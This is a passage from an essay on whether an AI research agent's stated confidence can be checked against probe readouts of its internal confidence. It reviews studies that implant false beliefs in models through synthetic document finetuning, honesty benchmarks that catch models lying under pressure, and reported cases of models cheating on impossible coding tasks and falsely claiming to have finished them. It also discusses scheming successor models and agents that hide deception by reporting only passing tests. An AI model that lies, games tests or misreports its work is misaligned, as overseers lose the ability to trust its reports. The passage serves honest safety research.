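Elga points out that this means deferring both to her information and to her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from her information. Either can fail without the other. A forecaster who is drunk may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A sober one may reason perfectly but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. In that case, Elga says, you should adopt the credence she would have if she knew what you know:

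P(A | the advisor has credences P′) = P′(A | X)

where X is your extra information. Suppose the manager has heard that another team's model, after treatment with M, began to deceive people again when it went through a later round of training. The research agent doesn't know this. Even if she trusts its judgment completely, she shouldn't adopt its 90%. She should tell it about the other model and ask again.

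Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If your weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she was crazy. And since nobody is certain of their ability to pick good advisors, even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve complete trust.

The formula also assumes that you know the expert's credence. The manager knows only what the agent stated, so relying on its statement takes two steps. She has to accept that the stated confidence equals the agent's credence, and she has to accept that this credence deserves adoption. If the statement tells her nothing about A beyond what it reveals about the agent's credence b, then

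P(A | it states x) = Σ P(A | its credence is b) × P(its credence is b | it states x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of b. A match changes the probabilities of the agent's various possible credences. It doesn't change how often claims with a given credence are true.

In the earlier example of a hundred past claims, 60% of those with a confidence of 0.90 were true. Suppose 30% of claims in which the agent has a credence of 0.50 are true. Before looking at any readout, the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent's credence in M is 0.90 and a 30% chance that it is 0.50 and the agent is exaggerating. Her probability that M works should be 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51. If a match then raises the 70% to 95%, her probability rises to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.585.

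A match can make the conclusion more likely to be correct because it makes hidden doubts less likely. But even if she were certain that the agent was sincere, her confidence in the conclusion would rise only to 0.60. To go higher, she needs evidence that the agent's confident claims about training methods are true more than 60% of the time, or evidence about M itself. If the agent's credences didn't discriminate between true and false claims, so that claims at 0.90 and at 0.50 were true equally often, the match wouldn't change her confidence at all.

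Witness testimony has the same structure. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* credits Wigmore with observing that most inference from evidence runs through several stages. When a witness who is not fully credible says the defendant was at the scene, the court has to assess how likely it is that he was there. Even if it is certain that he was, it still has to assess how strongly his presence bears on whether he committed the crime.

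### The error in the belief cancels

Some algebra shows why the comparison can't reveal whether the agent's belief is warranted. It is convenient to work in *log-odds*, where a probability q becomes ln(q / (1 − q)). On this scale 0.50 is 0, 0.90 is 2.20 and 0.10 is −2.20, and errors can add up without pushing a probability above 1 or below 0. Four quantities matter, all in log-odds:

- t is the warranted confidence, the one that the laboratory's evidence about M supports.
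- b = t + e is the agent's belief, and e is the error in it.
- s = b + u is the stated confidence, and u is whatever the agent adds in reporting, by lying or by habit.
- p = b + v is the readout, and v is the readout's own error.

Checking for a match means taking the difference:

s − p = (t + e + u) − (t + e + v) = u − v

The warranted confidence t and the error e both drop out. In the table, the agent always states 0.90 and the readout is always 0.54 too low in log-odds. The first four columns of numbers are probabilities, and the last two are in log-odds.

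| Case | Warranted | Believed | Stated | Readout | e (log-odds) | s − p (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound belief | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Overconfident belief | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| Badly wrong belief | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 4.39 | 0.54 |
| Sound belief, exaggerated report | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 | 2.33 |

The manager sees only the stated confidence and the readout, so she can't tell a sound belief from a badly wrong one. The two differ only in the case of the exaggerated report, where the agent's belief was exactly what the evidence supports.

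The error e covers both failures that Elga distinguishes. Part of it may come from missing information, such as the other team's result. The rest comes from poor judgment about the information the agent has, such as blaming nine relapses on bad translations. Both parts are included in the belief, so they cancel when stated confidence is compared with internal confidence.

A match may still carry some information about e, because e and u may have a common cause. Training that favors reports of success might make an agent both overconfident and prone to exaggerate. A match would then suggest that training hadn't affected the agent this way, and its belief would probably be a little more accurate too. But the agent might instead have come to believe the false reports that training rewarded, as Evans and colleagues warned. In that case, u would be small because e was large. The manager can't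 determine from a match alone which effect is stronger in her agent.

### False beliefs that look like knowledge

It would still be reassuring if a badly wrong belief looked different inside the model from a sound one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving models false beliefs. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim was true, then used a language model to turn the description into many varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They then trained a model further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts, a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and one false claim at a time.

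They chose 24 claims in four classes, according to how plausible the model would find them beforehand.

| Class | An example | What the claim has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports contradict it, but general knowledge doesn't |
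| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | It sounds plausible but fails on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science contradicts it |

For comparison, they also tried to convey each claim through the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and by directly editing the parts of the network involved in a fact. For the prompts, they had a model write 20 persuasive versions per claim and kept the best.

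The researchers tested whether a model used the false claim or only repeated it. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The finetuned models used the false claims in tasks like these, except that they did not use the egregious ones in practical tasks. A belief about gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting worked about as well as finetuning, while direct editing mostly failed.

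They then challenged the beliefs. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Finetuned models mostly kept their beliefs, except for some egregiously false ones, and often tried to persuade the other model in the debates. In tests on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, none of four ways of making it think longer consistently weakened six implanted beliefs. In one of these runs, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

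The most direct evidence about a readout comes from probes. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on the 70-billion-parameter model's activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They applied it to pairs of statements, one that fit the implanted claim and one that fit the real fact. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. This happened at a high rate in most classes of claim, though not for the most egregious ones, so the probe's result often matched a false statement by the model.

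In the same test, the standard probe also classified false claims from the system prompt as true at a high rate, although the models often abandoned those claims when someone argued with them. So this probe, on its own, doesn't distinguish a deep belief from one the model holds only for the length of a conversation.

Slocum and colleagues then tried harder to find a difference. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested each probe on the remaining one. This procedure had a good chance of finding any single direction in the activations that marked implanted falsehoods as false. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and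 three of the five about earlier events.

Catching a claim in this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to whether a text seemed normal or hypothetical. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have responded to their style.

The claim about M most resembles the events after the training data ends, because it is recent and plausible, and nothing the agent learned earlier contradicts it. If the agent had absorbed a false belief about M from, say, a series of overoptimistic reports by other agents, these results suggest that a probe might well fail to flag it. The comparison isn't exact, because the research agent reaches its conclusion by running experiments, and a belief it worked out for itself may be represented differently inside the agent from one it absorbed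 from thousands of documents.

The experiments also did not directly measure degrees of confidence. A judge model sorted each answer by whether it fit the false claim or the true one, skipping ambiguous answers, and the probes sorted statements into true and false. The experiments therefore don't show that a model that states 90% confidence in an implanted falsehood also has 90% internal confidence in it. For blatant falsehoods, even the yes-or-no result did not hold, since the models abandoned those beliefs under scrutiny and the beliefs' internal representations stayed distinguishable from those of real knowledge. An agent is therefore less likely to hold an absurd belief undetected than a plausible one. Unfortunately, the manager is also likely to miss plausible errors.

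In a follow-up, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put the false claim in the prompt instead of in the training data. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document starting with its fact in a special tag, so that the model would believe any new fact in that tag. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts that the model hadn't trained on, the rate of belief was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. The beliefs were weaker under repeated pushback than those from finetuning on a single fact.

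Sutradhar and Roger also used a *Jacobian lens*, a different kind of readout that translates activations from the middle of the network into words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" came up while the model was answering. When the tag held a false fact, these words came up strongly in the original model, but in the trained model they came up about as little as they did for a true fact. So this second readout also gave no sign that the belief was wrong.

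The paper is cautious about a version of the model that was trained further with a reward for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This version scored higher on some tests of belief, but the training had optimized what those tests measure, so the model may only have learned to stop naming its source.

The original model's behavior is the more encouraging part of the study for the research agent. When the model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. If a briefing tells an ordinary agent that M has passed an outside audit, the agent may repeat the claim, but it may also cite the briefing. The manager can then check the briefing, which she wouldn't know to do if the agent gave only "90%".

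### Separate scores for honesty and accuracy

Implanted beliefs show that a model can be sincere and wrong. A model can also be right and insincere, and an evaluation that doesn't separate sincerity from accuracy will misjudge both cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately. For each question, it compares the statement S that a model makes under pressure, the belief B that it expresses without pressure, and the truth T. The model lies if S differs from B and is inaccurate if B differs from T.

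Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a verifiable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that a different figure would suit better. The researchers then ask the model three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. They don't count its statement as a lie in that case, or when it is evasive. A judge model extracts the answers, and on 150 examples the resulting labels matched human labels 86.4% of the time.

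Ren and colleagues determined the model's belief in this test from what it said when it had no incentive to mislead, not from its activations. As another check, they took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether it had told the truth. Its admissions agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

Among the models listed, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Highly capable models tended to be accurate on more than 70% of the belief questions, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These models date from early 2025 or before, and laboratories have since replaced them, so the rates don't describe the agents now doing research. The method still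 applies, as does the finding that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

The negative correlation with honesty may partly come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. For example, a small model might have consistent beliefs on 50% of the questions and a large one on 90%. If each lied in 40% of the cases where it had a belief, the small model would be scored as lying on 20% of all questions and the large one on 36%, even though they were equally prone to lie.

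Checking for a match is like comparing S with B, except that a readout replaces the neutral questions. For the poverty rate, Ren and colleagues could also look up T and compute accuracy. The manager can't look up whether M removes deception, so she can score the agent's honesty on this claim but not its accuracy.

### What a readout adds about the truth

One could reasonably object that a readout ought to give the manager some further evidence about M, because it is a second measurement of what the agent believes, and the agent's belief is evidence about M.

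Averaging the stated confidence and the readout gives a slightly better estimate of the warranted confidence. If the reporting errors u and v are independent and equally variable, the average has half the reporting variance of either one alone, but it still contains all of the belief error e. Suppose e has a standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds, and u and v have 0.5 each. The stated confidence alone then typically misses the warranted confidence by √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12, while the average misses it by √(1.0² + 0.5²/2) = 1.06, an improvement of about 5%. Adding more readouts of the same belief could not bring the typical error below 1.0.

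If the agent's beliefs were very good, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 for e, the same calculation would reduce the error from 0.54 to 0.41. So a readout helps most when people already have reason to think the agent is competent. In this simple model, the gain also comes from having a second measurement, whether or not it matches the first.

Agreement between independent witnesses is better evidence for a conclusion than a match within one agent. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, observes that a witness can lose credibility by reporting something improbable, and that agreement between independent witnesses can restore it. An agent's stated confidence and a readout of its internal confidence aren't independent in this way, because whatever misled the agent affects both. A second agent that designs its own experiments on M has its own belief error, so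 its agreement is evidence about M as well as about the first agent's mind. Two copies of the same model reading the same flawed test results would share most of their error, so the manager should count them as little more than one witness.

The objection is stronger when researchers have trained the probe to predict correctness. Such a probe may follow the warranted confidence instead of the agent's belief, so that p = t + w, where w is the probe's error. Then

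s − p = e + u − w

and the belief error no longer cancels. In the overconfident case from the table, an accurate probe of this kind would read 0.60 against the stated 0.90, and the manager would see the problem. The probe on forecasts described earlier, which was better calibrated than the forecasting model's own statements, suggests that this can work.

A match with a probe that has proved accurate on similar claims is evidence that M works. But most of that evidence comes from the probe's reading, which the manager would have even if the agent had stated no confidence. The match is also harder to interpret as a sign of sincerity, because an overconfident agent could produce one by understating its confidence.

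A probe trained on true and false statements may not track the truth, either. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on correct labels, but it still classified the implanted falsehoods as true, because the model's beliefs mostly matched the truth on the training questions. Their more demanding probes did better because they were trained on other falsehoods that the model believed. A laboratory could do the same by collecting cases in which its agents were confidently wrong about a training method and people later found out. It should still expect to miss some errors, since the falsehoods that escaped those probes were the recent and plausible ones.

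## Does sincere and calibrated confidence show good research judgment?

An agent with poor research judgment could still report its confidence sincerely and be well calibrated. Suppose the laboratory has good evidence that the research agent reports the confidence it has, and 90% of the claims it made with 90% confidence have turned out true. The manager then seems entitled to treat the agent's figure for M as a 90% chance. But the agent could have this record without being able to tell good methods from bad ones, and the record covers only claims that the agent thought to make and that people could later settle.

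### Calibrated confidence that doesn't help anyone choose

Suppose the agent has assessed 20 training methods, 12 of which remove the deceptive behavior, and gave each a 60% chance of working. It is perfectly calibrated, but a manager choosing a method would do as well choosing at random. A second agent gave ten of the methods a 90% chance, and nine of them work. It gave the other ten a 30% chance, and three of them work. This agent is also perfectly calibrated, and a manager who picks from its top ten will succeed 90% of the time.

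The Brier score rewards this difference. Under the payments described earlier, the first agent earns an average of 0.76 per claim and the second 0.85. For any perfectly calibrated agent,

average score = 1 − r(1 − r) + average of (x − r)²

where r is the share of all the claims that are true, here 0.6, and x is the confidence stated for each claim. The last term is zero for an agent that always says 60%. It grows as the agent's figures move away from the average while staying calibrated, which takes some knowledge of which methods work.

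A good overall record can also hide poor calibration on the claims that matter most. Suppose an agent made 100 claims with 90% confidence. Of these, 80 were about engineering, such as whether a script had run correctly, and 78 of those were true. The other 20 were about what a result meant, and 12 of those were true. In total, 90 claims were true, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated, although its interpretations were right only 60% of the time. The laboratory could discover this by scoring the two kinds of claim separately, but settling what a result means is much harder than checking whether a script ran.

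### From single claims to a conclusion

The conclusion about M depends on five other claims. The original model must have deceived users in the test conditions, and the training run must have gone as planned. The test prompts must bring out the behavior if it is still there, the grader must recognize deceptive answers, and the result must hold up when someone repeats the training. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in each claim and is calibrated on claims of each kind.

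If errors in the five claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the errors always occur together, it is 95%. If they never occur together, it is 75%, because the five 5% risks add up to 25%. An AI could be perfectly calibrated on individual claims in all three cases.

The agent's 90% for M therefore doesn't follow from its five 95% figures, though it could be right. For example, there might be a 3.7% chance of one flaw that makes all five claims false, such as a bug that loaded the wrong model throughout, and each claim might also have a 1.3% chance of failing independently. The chance that all five hold is then about 90%. To know whether this is realistic, the agent has to understand how a single flaw could affect several of its experiments.

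Shared errors help in this case because the conclusion needs all five claims. They hurt when several results each support the conclusion separately. Suppose the manager starts with even odds that M only hides the behavior, and ten tests then find nothing. If each test has a 50% chance of missing a hidden behavior and the misses are independent, all ten would miss it only once in 1,024 cases, so the probability that M hides the behavior falls to 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot, perhaps because one program wrote all the prompts, the probability is about 9%.

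*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The risk seems low if the papers are treated as independent. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher. The researchers stress that the risk can be underestimated in this way even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty. They propose testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events. A laboratory could do this with questions that people have already settled, by asking its agent how likely each of several claims is to be true and how likely they are all to be true.

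### A measure that misses the point

Neither 77% nor 95% accounts for a consideration that the agent never raised. Suppose the agent measured deception by how often the model claims to have run a test that it didn't run, and M reduces this rate to zero. All five claims are true, but the model now deceives people in another way. It runs ten tests and reports only the three that passed. Everything it writes is true, so the agent's measure stays at zero even though the deception that the manager cares about continues.

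If there is a 70% chance that a rate of zero means the deception is gone, and this doesn't depend on the five claims, the 77% falls to 54% and the 95% to about two thirds. The arithmetic is easy, but it takes research judgment to ask whether the measure is any good and to choose a sensible figure like the 70%.

I think good calibration can, in principle, account for overlooked problems. If conclusions like the one about M often failed for reasons nobody had thought of, an agent calibrated on such conclusions would state lower confidence in them, just as a weather forecaster can be calibrated without knowing every cause of rain. But this requires a long record of conclusions of the same kind, and people have settled few claims about hidden deception. Even a confidence figure that allows for unknown problems on average doesn't help the manager find them. If the agent had told her that its measure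 doesn't cover omissions, she would know which experiment to ask for next.

### Agents that could do the engineering

An experiment with AI agents doing research suggests that this gap exists in practice. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, computing power for experiments and $3,000 of model usage. The original papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

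The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent was studying a type of model that works on tables, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data such a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. The grader called this "a huge leap". The other agent was studying the personas that language models adopt. It had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours.

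Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and give them up when the evidence went the other way. Each agent could also ask for a review from a second AI that saw only the finished paper, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. In its final review of the paper on tables, the second AI objected that negative results for six hand-designed statistics don't establish that no advantage exists, which is close to what the human grader said.

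So the agents had the most important criticism and didn't act on it properly. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept their basic approach. The AI reviews also listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them about equal weight. The research agent could make the same mistake with M. It might say in the eleventh of 20 limitations that its test prompts were hand-picked, and a reader could easily miss that this one undermines the conclusion.

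The results don't show that the AI reviewers had good judgment, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues make this point too. They would also need some good papers to find out whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

We can't tell from the study whether the agents were calibrated. Its confidence scores, 4 and 5 out of 5, are the human graders' confidence in their own verdicts, and the graders assessed the papers rather than any probabilities from the agents. The study is therefore evidence of poor judgment in agents that seem to have been candid, but it doesn't directly show that calibrated agents can have poor judgment.

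The study is also small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about whether the failures show poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on one view. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all the failures when it was run on one of the questions with different software. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

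### Work that people can't reliably grade

Human experts could see what was wrong with those two papers. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried about errors that experts would miss. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge whether the next generation is safe. This research produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. The plan can succeed only if this estimate is calibrated and shows that the risk is low.

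They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether there is a bus in a picture, even though nobody can specify exactly what a bus looks like. But on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, human feedback can produce the evaluation simulators described earlier, which give the answer that people believe.

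Safety research has several tasks of this kind. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to choose substitutes, such as honesty tests or probes, and decide how much they can infer from the results about the model's real behavior. They also have to combine results whose errors may be related, and decide which lines of research deserve more effort. All of these tasks arise with M. For example, the agent's rate of false reports is a substitute for a direct measure of deception, and someone has to decide how good a substitute it is.

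Science usually recovers from errors like these because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think safety researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because an overoptimistic assessment may lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

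This makes the calibration of overall safety assessments very hard to check. A laboratory might make five of them, each at 99% confidence, and see no disaster. But an assessor that was right only 90% of the time would also get through five without an error in 59% of cases. Five successes would therefore be weak evidence that the assessor is right 99% of the time rather than 90%, and each test would risk a disaster.

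Human researchers also make errors of judgment, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors will probably be harder to find, partly because training favors work that looks right to reviewers and partly because AI mistakes can differ from human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read.

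These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often they would lead to a false assessment. Some of its evidence also concerns honesty more than judgment. It cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Comparing stated with internal confidence might help catch lies like those, but it wouldn't catch a bad measure that an AI chose sincerely.

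### What people would need from an AI they defer to

The Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs also looks beyond sincerity, mostly assuming that other work has dealt with scheming and other problems that would make tests of an AI's behavior very misleading. A match between stated and internal confidence on M wouldn't show that these problems had been dealt with, since an agent can be sincere about M and scheme about something else. But even if they had been, according to the essay, it would probably still be difficult to get AIs that people could safely leave in charge.

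The remaining requirements are largely matters of judgment. The AIs have to reason well where feedback is poor and do good work on messy conceptual questions that people can hardly check. Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in safety research, including in thinking of important considerations and making strategic decisions under uncertainty. The AIs also have to apply these abilities in earnest throughout the equivalent of years of work. Calibration across many domains is one of the desirable habits the essay lists, along with open-mindedness and freedom from motivated reasoning.

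The essay argues that AIs would probably be good enough if they reasoned about as well as any one of several thoughtful safety researchers, although worse reasoning might make the work several times slower. It mostly rejects the objection that good judgment in the field must be out of reach for AIs because these researchers disagree a great deal with each other. The first AIs could also improve the judgment of later ones if they were good enough to recognize improvements, but according to the essay, nobody really knows how good they would need to be.

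Good research judgment is hard to test for because checking a project may take people as long as doing it. One of the essay's ideas is to use tasks that have a checkable answer but still require good judgment along the way. For example, people could give a large budget to an AI that has never trained on forecasting and ask it to make the best forecasts it can. The AI would have to decide how to spend the budget, perhaps by training a copy of itself to forecast, and how to combine the results. People could score the forecasts when the events happen. Accurate probabilities would be some evidence of good judgment, because the AI had to work out for itself how to get them. Asking a model for its confidence in a finished answer tests much less of that judgment.

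Another idea is to test whether an AI can reproduce or improve on research that human experts have done but never published, much as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Redwood Research also suggests deliberately training AIs with weaker human oversight, then checking them with better oversight to see how much their work deteriorates when their trainers can't judge it well. If it deteriorates a lot, there is less reason to trust an AI on questions that even the best human graders can't judge.

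### Learning judgment from research that people can check

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful that people can evaluate much of this work. He agrees that they are bad at evaluating research when all they can do is think and argue about it, as in philosophy or futurism, but he sees a lot of AI safety research as normal science, in which researchers propose an interpretation of some result, derive predictions from it and run further experiments. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Companies will also want AIs that can do research in those fields, so they will have a strong economic incentive to work out how to evaluate it.

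On this view, the question about M is easier to answer than it looks. If M only hid the deceptive behavior, a little further training might bring it back, whereas a model that had really lost it might need much more. The agent could test this prediction. Someone has to think of it first, but a colleague who suspects that M hides the behavior can propose it without understanding how the agent reached its 90%.

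Carlsmith hopes that AIs that are good at experimental research could do a huge amount of it, including research on how to evaluate conceptual work. For example, they could test whether debates between AIs help people reach the right answer, or study how an AI's behavior carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He is cautiously optimistic that humans and AIs can get AIs to the level of top human safety researchers this way, without major conceptual advances that can't be tested by experiment.

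Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it may seem. He accepts that a case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. They differ mainly on how far experiments can correct bad judgment before it does serious harm. I find Carlsmith's optimism reasonable for a single method like M, which the laboratory can test on weak models first, but less reasonable for handing over most research to AIs.

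Joshua Clymer proposes training good judgment directly in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He is responding to the worry that people who can't do alignment research themselves will only train AIs to repeat their own bad ideas. He would grade how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. For example, he would ask how student loan policies affect university enrollment, but not whether guns should be legal. Developers could train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate important decisions. The agents' conclusions only have to be better than those people would otherwise reach.

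This could teach what calibration leaves out, but graders may not recognize the most important uncertainty when an agent misses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, raised a similar objection in the comments on Clymer's earlier essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He imagines a funder that wants an AI to tell it honestly whether the funder's views on AI risk are groundless. He asks how the ratings of the funder's judges could produce an AI that tells them they are wrong if they always reward essays that reassure them.

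Clymer replied that an AI could simulate a top researcher working for three months, then help build and check a simulation of six months' work, and so on. Each step would be small, so the main task would be to make sure the next AI wasn't faking its good behavior. Another commenter objected that many short pieces of work can't replace one long one, and that a similar earlier experiment had failed. Clymer conceded that he didn't expect this particular scheme to work efficiently and had used it mainly as an illustration. His proposal also depends on the agents being roughly honest at the start and staying that way.

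His more practical suggestion is to keep several years of research out of an agent's training data and see how much of it the agent can rediscover. The laboratory could adapt this to the question about M by collecting past cases in which a training method seemed to remove some behavior and later work showed that the method had only hidden it. The agent would see only the evidence available before the discovery, and graders would check whether it proposed an experiment that could have exposed the problem. That would test whether the agent notices what is missing, at least for the kinds of mistake people have already found.

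## What can a mismatch mean besides dishonesty?

Suppose the probe had returned 0.60 for the claim about M, while the agent still stated 90%. The gap of 0.30 is the agent's reporting error minus the readout's error, so it could come entirely from the readout, though the manager may suspect the agent of exaggerating. Even when the error is the agent's, it can come from habit, with no attempt to mislead.

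### Early evidence on whether models "lie"

Around 2023, several researchers noticed that probes were slightly better than language models' own answers at telling true statements from false ones. Some described this as lying, because the models seemed to hold the truth internally but write something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that description on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each possible answer with the output of a linear probe on its last layer, which they had trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Neither model stated a confidence, so strictly this compares two readouts, but it was an early attempt to sort such disagreements by cause.

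They distinguished three kinds:

- In *confabulation*, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- In what they call "deception", in quotation marks, the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to two options) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J. The last column uses a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions.

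| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The model and the probe rarely contradicted each other confidently on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Averaging the model's answers with the probe's beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and question set, though the gain was substantial only on SciQ. So the model's answers contained information the probe missed, which would be surprising if they were only a distorted version of what the probe read.

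"Deception" was common only on the CREAK dataset, where the model's answers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought that better prompts for CREAK probably exist. A model that misunderstands the format can be confidently wrong on many questions without hiding anything. The probe had also trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of question, its answers on CREAK became 4 percentage points more accurate than the probe's.

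Even a clear case in this class doesn't establish intent. Liu and colleagues call the pattern necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Human deception also involves a view of what the listener believes, and these models showed no sign of having one. They are also far weaker than today's models, so the rarity of "deception" in them is weak evidence of how often a current research agent misleads people. For newer models too, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats showing that an answer is false and showing that it is strategically deceptive as separate evaluation problems.

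### Stated values that bunch near the top

Mismatches are common even when a model has no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for 30 models from three families. They used eight tasks with fixed answer options, such as judging grammar or answering general-knowledge questions. The weak correlation on individual questions mentioned earlier, 0.135, comes from these tasks. They analyzed two further tasks with free answers separately, using semantic entropy.

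Stated and internal confidence appeared to agree much better when the researchers averaged both within each combination of task, model and prompt. The correlation between the averages was 0.48. A laboratory that reported only this figure would overstate how well the readout can check a single conclusion. The agent's stated confidence might be higher on easy subjects than on hard ones, as it should be, and still be a poor guide to whether M in particular works.

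Part of the explanation is instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that follows requests. The tuned models often stated higher confidence, and their token probabilities also piled up near 1. When both figures barely vary, they can't rise and fall together by much. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model:

| Measure | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
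|---|---|---|
| Correlation on individual questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), and the difference in distance is barely significant, but the loss of calibration is much clearer. With distances of this size, many answers to ordinary quiz questions would count as mismatches under a tolerance of 0.10.

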